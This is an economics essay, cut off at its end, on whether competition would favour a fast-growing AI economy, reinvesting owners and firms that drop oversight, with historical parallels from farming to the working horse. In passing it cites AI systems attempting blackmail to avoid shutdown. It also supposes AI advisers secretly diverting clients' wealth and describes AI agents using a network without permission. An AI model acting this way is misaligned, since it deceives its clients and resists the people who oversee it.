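Korinek and Stiglitz also expect AI knowledge to spread less easily than earlier technology because private companies hold much of the knowledge and data. DeepSeek's success is evidence against this, at least for countries with many skilled engineers, and they name China as a possible winner. Their argument applies best to countries that have little to offer except cheap labour, whereas Davidson's expectation that AI will spread widely fits countries like Germany, which already have factories.

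### When resources limit growth

Slower-growing economies have more time to catch up than one would expect from growth rates alone, because the fastest-growing one stops growing once it has reached the limits of technology and used up its room to expand. Suppose two countries each control half of the world's usable land, energy and materials, and one reaches those limits forty years before the other. For much of that time, the first country may produce nearly all of the world's output, but once the second reaches the limits too, each produces half of it.

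In the long run, shares of world income depend on who controls the resources, and early speed matters only if the leader uses its advantage to secure more of them. Owners of scarce resources needn't grow fast. If minerals always earned 10% of world income, as in Korinek and Suh's example, a country that owned half the minerals would keep 5% of world income, however large the machine economy became. If minerals were hard to replace, their share could be much higher. In the extreme case where machines replace workers perfectly, Korinek and Stiglitz find that all the long-run gains from technology go to the owners of natural resources. All of this assumes that the machine economy pays for the minerals instead of taking them.

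The largest resources don't belong to anyone yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so Davidson suggests that capturing the rest could raise output about a billionfold, or thirty doublings, if materials allowed. A country that controlled most of this energy would have a far larger economy than any country that stayed on Earth, even if both had the same technology.

A country with 60% of world output might claim only 60% of the resources in space, in which case its share wouldn't rise. But claiming those resources could make a temporary lead permanent. If a country had 90% of world output because its technology was ahead, others would eventually catch up on Earth by copying that technology. Copying would no longer be enough to catch up if the leader had already claimed 90% of the solar system.

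Davidson leaves open whether the first country to expand into space could take far more than its share of output. It might if its early bases there let it build later ones much faster than anyone else. Other countries would have good reason to resist, unless the leading country could convince them that it would respect their sovereignty. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but a country that had outgrown all the others might not feel bound by it.

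## Whether competition favours the firms and owners that reinvest most

Firms and investors compete for shares of the economy, and those that accumulate capital faster end up with larger shares. This process is called economic selection. If it favours whoever reinvests most, an economy could serve human wants less and less without anyone choosing that outcome.

The modern version of the idea comes from Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. Alchian argued that firms cannot set out to maximise profits, as economists usually assumed, because nobody knows in advance what an action will earn. He thought economists could still predict a lot, because only firms that make profits survive, whatever their managers intended. He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on random roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is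 can predict where the travellers will end up, even though they chose their roads at random.

Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, quotes another of Alchian's examples, in which wages rise but every businessman says he won't adjust his workforce. Firms that already employ fewer people per machine then have lower costs than their competitors, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up with fewer workers. Cheap AI could shift production away from people in the same way, even if no manager replaced anyone.

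In 1953, Milton Friedman went further than Alchian, arguing that economists can treat firms as if they maximised profits because those that don't will fail. Alchian had argued only that a firm has to do better than its actual competitors, as in a race that the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf".

Lucky firms can also be mistaken for skilful ones. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have again won the same number of tosses. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years about a dozen. A company's long life is therefore poor evidence of good management unless one knows how many companies started.

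### Why profitable firms may not grow

Profits make a firm grow only if someone reinvests them:

growth rate = profit per unit of capital × share of profit reinvested

Suppose one firm earns 20% a year on its capital and pays three-quarters of that to its owners, so it grows 5% a year. A less efficient rival earns 10% but reinvests everything, so it grows 10%. If they start out the same size, after thirty years the less efficient firm has 80% of their combined capital.

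In 1964 the economist Sidney Winter built a model to check Friedman's claim. As Tokumaru describes it, profitable firms in the model grow by reinvesting, but even then it takes very strict conditions for only the profit-maximisers to survive. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2014), in *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow*, consider firms that differ in how much they want to expand. The firm with the lowest costs then need not grow fastest, so selection may act on profits and willingness to reinvest together.

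The evidence suggests that competition favours profitable firms less strongly than Friedman supposed. *Testing the Principle of "Growth of the Fitter"* followed 9,721 French manufacturing firms from 1996 to 2002. Higher past profits led to faster growth in sales and employment, but to slower growth in value added. However, people ran all these firms, and many owners are content with a business that stays the same size. If AI managers were instructed to reinvest as much as possible, profits and growth would be much more closely linked.

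In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999), Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner show that a firm is certain to fail eventually if it maximises the expected value of its dividends, with later dividends counting for less. Such a firm keeps only a limited reserve and pays out the rest, because its owners would rather have the money now. At some point, a long enough run of losses exhausts the reserve. Firms that retain more have some chance of surviving forever. Selection can therefore eliminate firms whose managers faithfully serve their owners' interests.

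Schaffer shows in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm with market power may gain an advantage by giving up some profit if this hurts its competitors more. For example, a large company might sell below cost. Blume and Easley point out in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) that each firm's profitability depends on prices, which change as some firms grow and others shrink, so inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones.

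### Which investors survive

The theory makes more precise predictions about investors. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove that if markets are complete, meaning that people can insure against or bet on every possible event, only patience and beliefs determine who keeps a share of the wealth in the long run.

Economists measure patience with a discount factor, β. Someone with a β of 0.98 values consumption next year at 98% of the same consumption now. In the simplest case, where each year's outcome is independent of the last, an owner's chances depend on

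survival index = ln β − Σ p·ln(p/q)

where p is the true probability of each outcome and q is the probability the owner assigns to it. The sum is zero if her beliefs are exactly right and grows as they get worse. If one owner has a higher index than everyone else, the others' shares shrink towards zero.

If two equally rich owners have discount factors of 0.98 and 0.96 and logarithmic utility (a common assumption about preferences), the patient owner spends 2% of her wealth each year and the impatient one spends 4%. If both have accurate beliefs, the ratio of her wealth to his doubles every 34 years. The table shows what happens if each year is equally likely to be a boom or a bust, and the impatient owner knows this but the patient one may not. It assumes half the years turn out to be booms.

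| Chance of a boom, according to the patient owner | Her share after 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | 74% | 89% | 98% |
| 60% | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| 65% | 21% | 7% | 0.5% |

If she even slightly overestimates how often booms occur, she loses nearly all the advantage of her patience. She bets too much on booms, and he wins more from her in the busts than he loses to her in the booms.

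The impatient owner may still get richer in absolute terms. If capital returns 10% a year and both owners have accurate beliefs, his wealth grows 5.6% a year and the patient owner's grows 7.8%.

The proof assumes that total output stays within fixed limits, which wouldn't hold in an economy that doubled every year or two. In a growing economy, which owners gain most also depends on how quickly they tire of extra consumption, which η measures in the Ramsey rule. With Binder's return of 0.79 a year and an η of 2, reducing the discount rate ρ from 4% to 2% raises the growth of an owner's consumption only from 0.375 to 0.385 a year. Reducing η from 2 to 1.35 then raises it to 0.57. In a fast-growing economy, owners who tire of extra consumption more slowly would therefore gain on the rest much faster than owners who are only more patient.

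Real markets are also incomplete, and Blume and Easley show that owners with accurate beliefs can then lose out. Suppose some investors greatly overestimate what robots will earn and bid up the price. An investor with accurate beliefs sees that robots bought at that price will return very little, so she reasonably saves less and spends more. The optimists keep saving, and in the long run they own everything. In a complete market, she could have bet against their forecast and gained wealth at their expense.

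### Who inherits an automated economy

Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel apply similar reasoning to a fully automated economy. They expect wealth to go to those who start out richest, save most, invest roughly as the Kelly rule prescribes, and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep doing so.

The Kelly rule gives the fraction of her wealth an investor should stake to make it grow as fast as possible in the long run. Suppose a robotics venture is equally likely to double her stake or lose 60% of it each year. Although the average return is 20%, if she stakes everything, she has 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 times her original wealth after one good year and one bad one. If she stakes a third of her wealth each year, which is the Kelly fraction, she has 1.33 × 0.8 = 1.07 times as much. If she stakes two-thirds, she only breaks even.

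If everyone saves at the same rate and has access to the same investments, almost all wealth eventually belongs to those who invest in about this way. A more cautious investor may reasonably prefer a safer life, but her share still shrinks. According to Blume and Easley, investors with rational rules can lose everything to investors with irrational ones.

Starting wealth would matter more than it does now because nobody could catch up by working. Today, new fortunes displace old ones partly because founders and early employees own large shares of fast-growing companies. Trammell expects this to end once AI systems do the founders' work, since whoever owns the systems would also own what they create. A family that spent its capital could then almost never earn it back.

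Rich investors can also earn higher returns, because they can afford better advice and buy into private companies. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell thinks this share could keep rising, because outsiders find it hard to value companies whose main asset is secret technology. If AI made such companies easier to value, or made it easier for small savers to pool their money, the gap in returns could narrow.

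This prediction is about shares, and it could take a very long time to come true. The two owners in the earlier example would need about two centuries to reach shares of 98% and 2%. The prediction also depends on governments protecting the winners' property throughout.

### A trust that spends nothing

An AI system that manages a trust doesn't need houses or holidays, so it could reinvest everything. Suppose capital returns 30% a year and such a trust starts with 0.1% of all wealth. Other owners spend 10% of their wealth each year, so their wealth grows 20%.

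| Amount the trust must spend each year | Growth of the trust | Years until it owns half of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 86 |
| 5% of its assets | 25% | 169 |
| 10% of its assets | 20% | Never |

US law already requires charitable foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets a year, though Trammell says they can largely get around this. The rule stops a foundation from growing if its investments return 5%, but only delays the outcome if they return 30%, as the table shows. For the rule to work in a fast-growing economy, the required spending rate would have to rise with returns.

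A trust that spends nothing wouldn't outgrow every human owner on any timescale that matters. Someone with $1 trillion who spends $100 million a year spends only 0.01% of her wealth, and a trust that began with a thousandth of her wealth would need about 90,000 years to catch up. People who live on a substantial part of their capital would fall behind the trust, but they would fall behind thrifty billionaires almost as fast.

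Governments could also prevent this by limiting how long anyone can lock up wealth. Most Western countries set a precedent one or two centuries ago by abolishing the fee tail, a legal arrangement that kept land in one family by stopping heirs from selling it. Modern family trusts have brought back some of that control, and Trammell expects more of them, because people will see how much their descendants would lose by spending the capital. AI trustees might make such commitments stronger, since an AI system may be easier to bind to a policy than a person is.

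Trammell suggests extending the foundations' spending rule to individuals, either each year or over a lifetime, by capping inheritances. The rule would amount to a 100% tax on saving above some level. Some people would try to evade it by counting research and similar investments as spending. A tax on capital could also slow the growth of the largest fortunes if it taxed them at a higher rate than smaller ones.

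Owners' wishes are a further safeguard. A trust usually has beneficiaries, who may want to spend the money and can ask a court or a legislature to let them. To own half of everything after 86 years, the trust would have to withstand legal and political challenges throughout that time. But this safeguard works only if the law keeps people in charge of the assets that AI systems manage.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose an "algorithmic corporation" that AI systems would run but identifiable people would have to own. It could hold property and make contracts. Existing law is stricter about who can run a company. Delaware, for example, requires directors to be human. The owners of an algorithmic corporation could order it to pay dividends, but corporations whose owners took out less would grow faster, so the proposal wouldn't stop selection from favouring owners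 who rarely spend.

A reader's comment on Trammell's essay goes further, predicting that AI systems will end up owning nearly all the capital because rapid change creates new kinds of assets and AI systems will know which ones are valuable before people do. The essay assumes instead that anyone can buy the best AI investment advice and that the adviser works for the client.

Much depends on that assumption. Suppose people's wealth would grow 20% a year, but their AI advisers divert 1% of it annually into accounts the advisers control. If the advisers spend nothing from these accounts and earn the full 30%, they would own as much as their clients after 28 years. Even a small diversion would therefore matter far more than how much a trust saves, so auditing AI advisers is at least as important as limiting how much they save.

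### Firms that drop human oversight

Firms can become less human-centred even if people own every share. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to become better and faster than managers at choosing investments, organising supply chains and responding to markets. Companies that keep strict human oversight would then be at a serious disadvantage and might not survive.

They describe several other incentives that push the same way. A firm can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also brings payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, few of which have an equivalent for AI. And if people expect machines to take over a profession, fewer will train for it. This could undermine oversight even in firms that want it, because a company can't hire experienced accountants to check an AI system's bookkeeping if nobody has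 trained as a junior accountant for fifteen years.

In the GitHub study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI tools increased coding far more than software releases, probably in part because people still had to review the code. A firm that skipped the review could release more, but since the extra apps found few users, releasing faster may not have earned much.

There is much less evidence about AI systems running whole businesses. Arbel and colleagues cite AI agents that have planned and hosted a live event and completed software tasks that take experts nearly five hours. They also cite experiments in which AI systems attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. These examples show that agents can carry out long tasks and sometimes do things their owners would never approve, but they don't show whether a company earns more without human supervision.

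Oversight can pay for itself if mistakes are expensive. Suppose an AI system makes 100,000 decisions a year for a firm, and one in 10,000 is an error that costs $100,000. Reviewers who look at every decision cost $500,000 a year and catch 60% of the errors, which saves $600,000, so the firm has a financial reason to keep them. If a better system makes half as many errors, the reviewers save only $300,000, which is less than they cost, and the firm has a financial reason to let them go.

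Rare disasters strengthen the case for keeping human reviewers. Suppose there are 200 firms of equal size. Half keep human reviewers and grow 8% a year. The other half drop them and grow 10%, but each has a 2% chance every year of making a mistake that destroys it. After thirty years, only about 55 of the unsupervised firms are left. Each is 73% larger than a supervised firm, but the 100 supervised firms are still slightly larger in total. Managers who studied only the biggest companies would conclude that dropping oversight works, because their sample would leave out the firms that failed. If the annual risk were 1%, the unsupervised firms would hold 56% of the combined total.

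So whether selection favours careless firms depends on how much of the damage they have to pay for. Arbel and colleagues give a fictional example set in 2030, in which a user accepts an AI app's offer to speed up a slow internet connection. Three months later, FBI agents tell the user that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Dozens of AI agents from different companies took part, some of which no longer exist, and nobody can establish which agent was responsible. If courts can't trace harm to anyone, careless firms don't pay for it, and selection favours them. Limited liability has a similar effect, because a company worth $10 million that causes $1 billion of damage can lose only $10 million.

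Under the law Arbel and colleagues propose, algorithmic corporations would pay for the harm they cause, and badly governed ones would run out of money. That would make oversight profitable, but not necessarily human oversight. Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to audit and test the AI systems below them. Once those audits were cheaper and more reliable than human ones, liability would give firms a reason to stop using human auditors. Firms would then keep human reviewers only if customers paid extra for a person to be accountable or the law required human review.

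A law requiring people to approve firms' major decisions could work because, as Alchian pointed out, a firm only has to beat its actual competitors. If every firm in a market must comply, none loses customers to a rival that doesn't. But firms may try to change the rule. The economist Edith Penrose objected to Alchian in 1952 that firms act to alter their environment as well as adapt to it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their wealth to influence policy. The rule would also bind only firms within the government's reach, so its cost to them would depend on how much they compete with firms abroad.

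## What history shows when a faster-growing system meets a slower one

Growth models can estimate when a fast-growing economy would outweigh its neighbours, but they can't show what would happen to the people on either side. The best evidence on that comes from past cases in which one system expanded faster than another. In each case, it matters whether the faster system displaced the slower one, how it did so, and whether the people inside it gained.

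### Farmers and foragers

Farming is the clearest case of displacement. Twelve thousand years ago nearly everyone lived by foraging, and today almost nobody does. Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging*, compared how much food farmers and foragers got from an hour's work and found that the first farmers got no more. This is evidence against the obvious explanation, that farming spread because it was a better way to make a living.

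There are no records of Stone Age working hours, so Bowles used data on more recent foragers who hunted without guns and farmers who had only hand tools. For the farmers, he included the time spent husking and grinding grain and subtracted the grain they kept as seed or lost in storage. The farmers got 1,041 kilocalories per hour of work, about 63% of the foragers' 1,662. Allowing for bad harvests and the long wait for a crop lowers this to 58%.

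Most of the likely errors make early farming look more productive, relative to foraging, than it was. The recent farmers had metal tools and much better crops than early farmers did. Less than half of what people harvest from wild einkorn, an early wheat, is edible, compared with three-quarters for the domesticated kind. Farming peoples had also driven foragers off the richest coasts and riverbanks long before anyone measured foragers' returns. However, the forager figures vary widely and come from very few groups, and one of Bowles's two statistical tests falls just short of the usual threshold. It is therefore safer to conclude only that early farming was no more productive than foraging, not that it was much less productive.

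A family of foragers could still gain by farming a little. If foraging brought in 2,500 kilocalories an hour at best and only 800 at worst, the family could replace its worst hours with farming, which brought in about 1,000. But once only its best foraging hours were left, replacing those too would leave it with less food. This explains why some foragers began planting crops, but not why nearly all eventually stopped foraging.

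One explanation is population density. Farming produces more food per hectare than foraging, even if it produces less per hour of work. *Spread of the cycles* describes how additional foragers soon exhausted the wild food nearby, while early farmers with plenty of land could clear another field and get about the same return. Farming therefore becomes the better option above a certain density. At first people could return to foraging, and some did.

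Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, find little support in recent evidence for population pressure as an explanation for farming, and emphasise property instead. People have little reason to plant a field if their neighbours can take the harvest. A few groups of settled foragers seem to have already recognised private possession, which was easier to establish and defend for crops and livestock than for wild food. In an earlier version of the paper, Bowles and Choi wrote that farming could have emerged because it extended private property and reduced conflict within the group, even if it was not a superior technology at first.

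Once a few groups farmed, they could spread by having more children. Settled mothers can have children closer together because they don't have to carry two infants from camp to camp. Wells and Stock (2020), in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, attribute the population growth of early farmers mainly to shorter gaps between births, which more than made up for any rise in deaths.

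*Demography of grandmothering*, a study of the Agta people of the Philippines, gives a modern parallel. Settled mothers, who grow more of their food, have 7.7 children on average, and mobile mothers, who forage more, have 6.6. If the two groups lost the same fraction of their children, the settled group would grow tenfold relative to the other in 15 generations, or about 400 years, even if none of its members were better fed.

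Farmers also had military advantages. Bowles suggests that farmers had reason to invest in weapons because raiders could steal their stored grain and animals, and that farmers could then use these weapons and their greater numbers to take their neighbours' land.

In most of Europe, farmers replaced foragers instead of teaching them to farm. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) found that foragers in Denmark, who ate a lot of seafood, persisted for more than a thousand years after farming reached Central Europe. Then, about 5,900 years ago, farmers of Anatolian descent arrived, and the foragers contributed little to the later population's DNA. The genomes don't show whether the foragers died in fighting, caught new diseases or had fewer surviving children.

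About a thousand years later, people with ancestry from the eastern steppe replaced those farmers just as quickly. Farming continued in Denmark, although most of the families who had introduced it died out. By contrast, *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow in Stone Age Central and Eastern Europe* reports that the population around the lower Dnipro in Ukraine remained genetically much the same for over 4,000 years, from before the Neolithic until its end.

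### Whether the farmers gained

Early farmers' skeletons were often shorter than foragers', which is partly why anthropologists long thought that farming made people less healthy. Childhood hunger and illness stunt growth, but inherited genes also affect height, and the farmers who moved into Europe had different ancestors from the foragers they replaced.

Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the two causes. They measured the bones of 167 prehistoric Europeans and used DNA from the same skeletons to predict each person's height. Relative to these predictions, early farmers were 3.8 cm shorter than people who lived before farming. After a further adjustment for ancestry, the gap narrows to 2.8 cm and is no longer statistically significant. The result is suggestive at best, because the sample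 includes only 23 people from before farming and the genetic scores explain only about 8% of the variation in height.

The pattern also differs between regions. In *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (2023), Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues studied 3,507 skeletons from seven regions. In some places people were already getting shorter before they took up farming. In China and the Levant, where people domesticated their own crops over a long period, height stayed fairly stable. In Central and Northern Europe people later became taller, around the time the ability to digest milk spread.

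Where farming did harm health, recovery was very slow. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming in Central/Southeast Europe* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) describes stunted growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery. In Marciniak and colleagues' sample, heights rose relative to the genetic predictions through the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages.

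Large differences in wealth took just as long to become permanent. Bowles and Fochesato (2024), in *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality*, date lasting inequality to at least four thousand years after farming began. They suggest that an aggressively egalitarian culture may have prevented it until then. Inequality took hold once new farming methods made land and other material wealth more valuable relative to labour, and elites in early states had enough power to keep their wealth.

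Farming displaced foraging almost everywhere, mainly through births, deaths and probably violence. It spread because it could feed more people from the same land, whether or not it made individuals better off, and for thousands of years the average farmer may have gained little or nothing.

### States that could pay for war

In 1500 Europe consisted of hundreds of small states with weak central governments. By 1800 a handful of powerful states dominated it. Tax revenue decided which states could keep fighting, and the survivors could raise much more of it than their rivals, though their economies didn't necessarily grow faster.

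Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, explain why war built strong states only after it became expensive. In an invented example, two rulers each collect 50 in tax, and each could build a tax administration that would raise this to 100. The winner of a war also takes the loser's revenue. Each ruler wins half the time if luck decides wars, but if money decides them, a ruler with the administration beats one without it three times out of four. Building it costs 30 in a united country but 70 in a divided one, where local lords resist.

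| Situation | Expected gain from building | United country | Divided country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 50 | Builds | Doesn't build |
| Wars decided by luck | 25 | Doesn't build | Doesn't build |
| Wars decided by money | 62.5 | Builds | Doesn't build |

When luck decides wars, the threat of war discourages both rulers from building a tax system, since each has an even chance of losing it to the enemy. Once money decides wars, the united country builds one. The divided country still doesn't, even though it will now lose three wars out of four, because catching up would cost more than it would gain.

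Gennaioli and Voth test their theory with data from 374 battles. They attribute the rising cost of war to the "Military Revolution", a series of changes in military technology. Poland fits their account of divided states. A single member of its parliament could block new taxes, and by 1795 its neighbours had taken all of its territory.

The people who paid for these wars gained little from them at first. *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) compares early states to protection rackets, which charge people for safety from threats that the racketeers partly create. But rulers needed taxes and soldiers, and their subjects could resist providing them. *The State as Organized Crime* (Labaree, 2021), a commentary on Tilly's essay, lists the results of these struggles as armies under a degree of civilian control, a large tax bureaucracy, and petitions and parliaments through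 which people could complain.

Rulers conceded those protections because they couldn't fight without other people's money and bodies. Tilly adds that many newer states got their weapons and military training from foreign powers. Their rulers had less need to bargain with the population, and their armies often came to dominate the rest of the government. In an AI-driven economy, a government that could tax machines and fight with them would also have little need to bargain.

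### Britain, India and China

Industrial Britain grew much faster than India and China, which had been the world's largest manufacturers. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's share of world manufacturing output in *International Industrialization Levels from 1750 to 1980* (1982). The early figures are rough, but the shares changed so much that moderate errors wouldn't affect the overall pattern.

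| Country | 1750 | 1830 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2% | 10% | 19% |
| India | 25% | 18% | 2% |
| China | 33% | 30% | 6% |

According to Angus Maddison's estimates of historical GDP, Britain grew about 2% a year between 1820 and 1913 and India about 0.65%, a gap that is quite small by the standards of AI forecasts. India's output still rose by more than four-fifths, but its share of world output fell from 16% to 7.5%, and its textile industry lost much of its market.

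Cheaper production explains a large part of this. Harold Catling estimated that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took an Indian hand spinner more than 50,000 hours, compared with about 300 on the mules (spinning machines) that British mills used in the 1790s and 135 on the automatic mules of the 1820s. An Indian spinner could not have lived on a wage low enough to make up the difference.

But Britain also used force. The East India Company took control of Bengal after 1757, and under British rule India couldn't protect its weavers with high tariffs, as the United States did. Britain used warships to force China to open more ports to trade in 1842, and later treaties kept Chinese tariffs low. Historians disagree about how much Indian and Chinese industry would have survived if both countries had been free to set their own trade policy. China lost most of its share without becoming a colony, which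 suggests that technology would have caused much of the decline anyway.

Indians and Chinese fared much better than Denmark's foragers. They lost market share and, in India's case, self-government, but they remained the great majority in their own countries and could later adopt the technology that had displaced their industries.

British workers waited decades to gain much from industrial growth. Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' Pause*, finds that output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. If wages had kept up with output, workers in 1840 would have earned about 30% more. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose 90% and real wages rose 123%.

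Allen argues that the new technology greatly increased the demand for capital, which was scarce, so profits rose. Capitalists invested much of their profit, and as the capital stock grew, so did the demand for workers. The same process therefore produced the low wages of the first period and the high wages of the second.

Gregory Clark does not accept Allen's figures. His wage series rises faster, and he argues in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that unskilled workers were among the biggest winners from industrialisation. The two disagree mainly about when wages started to rise, and neither disputes that they eventually rose a great deal.

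Allen's account is encouraging for an automating economy only if machines still need workers. British wages caught up because each new mill had to hire people, and even then, someone who started work in 1780 would have died before wages began to catch up. If robots had run the new mills, wages might never have caught up.

### The working horse

Tractors first reduced and then eliminated the role of horses in farming. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that the role of human labour would decline in the same way.

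Machines didn't reduce demand for horses at first. According to Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to 21 million, as railways spread across the country. Trains replaced horses on long journeys but brought far more goods and passengers to stations, and horses carried them the rest of the way. Someone looking at this trend in 1900 could have concluded that engines increased demand for horses.

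Cars and trucks could replace horses for the rest of the journey, and tractors could replace them for ploughing. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at about 26 million in the late 1910s and fell to about 3 million by 1960. Over the same period, the number of tractors rose from a few tens of thousands to more than 4 million.

Clark points out that horses could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but it was too low to pay for their feed. At the peak, American farmers used roughly a quarter of their harvested cropland to feed horses and mules. As they bought tractors, they bred fewer horses and used the land for other things. Full automation could create a similar conflict if machines and people competed for the same land and energy.

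The comparison with horses is weaker than it first appears, because horses owned nothing and couldn't vote. Even if their labour is no longer needed, people can live on dividends from shares they own, and a majority of voters can tax the machines that replaced them to pay for what they need.

People also differ from horses in that they can learn new jobs. Tractors put farmworkers out of work too, and agriculture's share of US employment fell from about 40% in 1900 to under 10% in 1960. The workers moved to factories, shops and offices, but there was no other work for the horses. This ability to change jobs is the main reason past automation didn't permanently replace people as it did horses, but it would no longer help if machines could also do every new job.

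People would then depend on what they own and on their votes. Many people own little apart from their ability to work, so ownership protects them weakly unless governments spread it more widely. Votes protect people only as long as elected governments can control whoever controls the machines. The horse comparison is therefore a fair warning about wages, but it isn't a good way to predict people's income or survival.

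The horse population also partly recovered. The American Horse Council counted about 7 million horses in the United States in 2017, most of them kept for riding, racing and showing. Their numbers rose because people liked having them around, and people may likewise go on paying for human company and performance. But there were still far fewer horses than in 1915, and their owners decided how many there would be.

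### Slower societies that caught up or survived

In several cases the society with the early lead didn't keep it. By Maddison's estimates, Japan's income per person in 1870 was less than a quarter of Britain's, but by 1990 it was higher. Japan hired foreign engineers, imported machinery and copied much of its army, law and schooling from Europe and the United States. China's share of world output had fallen below 5% by 1950 and is now roughly a fifth, after adjusting for local prices.

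These countries recovered by adopting the system that had overtaken them. They kept their languages and governments, but factory work replaced most peasant farming and handicrafts. A country could catch up with an AI-driven economy in the same way, and it would survive as a country, but its economy would no longer be human-centred. Japan's rulers in the 1870s also had time to copy, which countries might not have if the leading economy doubled every year. Britain was growing about 2% a year, so a technology that took Japan twenty years to master was still worth having.

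Small rich states are a better example of survival without matching a rival's size. Luxembourg produces less than 0.1% of world output but has one of the highest incomes per person. Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore, in *The Size of Nations* (2003), argue that free trade greatly reduced the economic disadvantage of being small, because a small country can sell to markets it doesn't govern. The number of independent countries rose from 74 just after the Second World War to more than 190 by the end of the century.

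Size mattered much more in earlier periods. Tanisha Fazal (2007), in *State Death*, counts 207 states that existed at some time after 1816, of which 66 ceased to exist, most by force. Since 1945, conquest has almost never eliminated a state. Fazal attributes much of this change to a norm against conquest, supported particularly by the United States. That norm protected weak countries because powerful ones chose to uphold it. Many of the weak countries that survived also had strong allies or useful ports, and nearly all of them used the same technology as their larger neighbours. Their history shows that people can live well in a country with a tiny share of world output. It is less informative about whether a country could safely fall behind in technology too.

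### Welfare states and democracies

*Growing Public* (Lindert 2004) found no clear sign that larger welfare states slowed economic growth in rich countries, using data going back to 1880. The data cover large increases in social spending, such as Sweden's rise from about 1% of GDP in 1910 to around a third in 1995. This is evidence against the idea that societies that spend heavily on their people are always at a competitive disadvantage.

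He credits the way these countries designed their taxes and benefits. The largest welfare states relied heavily on taxes on consumption and work, and often taxed capital more lightly than countries that spent less. They also spent on things that made people more productive, such as health care and policies that helped mothers keep their jobs. Comparisons between countries can't rule out that Sweden would have grown even faster with a smaller state. But if large welfare states had slowed growth anywhere near as much as many economists expected, the effect should be visible in a century of data.

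Democracy seems to have increased economic growth. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson studied 175 countries between 1960 and 2010. They estimated that a country that becomes democratic has about 20% higher GDP per person after 25 years than it would otherwise have had. Dictatorships often fall during economic crises, so some of the growth that follows is only recovery. To account for this, they compared countries with similar recent GDP histories. They also estimated the effect separately, using the regional waves in which democracy tends to spread.

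This is good evidence against the idea that competition always favours regimes that ignore their people. But a gain of 20% over 25 years adds only about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth. That was a substantial advantage when rich countries grew 2% a year, but it would make little difference against an AI-driven economy growing at 20% or 30%.

The more important doubt is that inclusion may have helped because economies needed healthy, skilled people who were willing to work. Acemoglu and colleagues find that democracies invest more, educate more children, provide better health care and suffer less unrest, and that the benefits of democracy may be larger where more people have secondary schooling. Lindert's explanation also relies partly on making workers more productive. If machines did the work, the same spending on health and education might bring no such return.

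The growth formula from the AK model, g = sA − δ, shows how much this could matter. With Korinek and Suh's values, an economy that reinvests 30% of its output grows 5% a year. If government benefits lead people to consume another 5% of output, reinvestment falls to 25% and growth halves to 2.5%, unless the benefits also make capital more productive. A 20% increase in A would fully restore growth. Better schools and hospitals might achieve that in an economy that depends on people, because healthier and better-trained workers get more out of each machine. In a fully automated economy, hospitals would only be consumption, since production would not depend on workers' health.

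The owners of an AI-driven economy might still choose to pay for hospitals, since richer societies can afford to be more generous. An economy that grows 2.5% a year is also hardly a failure. But competition would no longer reward spending on hospitals, and could penalise it where economic selection favours high reinvestment.

Some benefits of inclusion don't depend on people's work. Voters and independent courts can stop a ruler from seizing a rival's factories or starting a ruinous war, and investors in robots would value that as much as investors in cotton mills did. However, investors mainly need protection for their own property, and a government can provide that without giving everyone else a vote. In 1780, less than 3% of the population of England and Wales could vote, yet British mill owners were investing in the new spinning machines with considerable confidence that they could keep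 the profits.

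## Whether a society could keep a slower, human-centred economy

People who saw an AI-driven economy coming could refuse to join it. Restrepo argues that workers as a group needn't earn less after AGI, because some of them could always set up a "no-AGI zone" and carry on as before.

His proof assumes that competitive markets arrange production efficiently, so moving workers or compute around can't raise output. Suppose total wages were 100 before AGI and 80 afterwards. In the model, workers produced everything before AGI, so output was also 100. If a representative 1% of the workforce moved into a zone that used only the old methods, they would produce 1, given constant returns to scale. The AI economy would lose what these workers were adding to it, which in a competitive market equals their wages, or 0.8. Total output would rise by 0.2, contradicting the assumption that moving workers can't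 raise it. So total wages can't have fallen below 100.

This works even if nobody lives in the zone. But the result covers only the total across workers, so many individuals could still lose. The proof also starts from an old economy with no compute at all, while people today already work with computers. Thompson and colleagues point out that workers could gain from the full move from no automation to full automation, yet lose from the part that is still ahead.

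### When the zone has to pay rent

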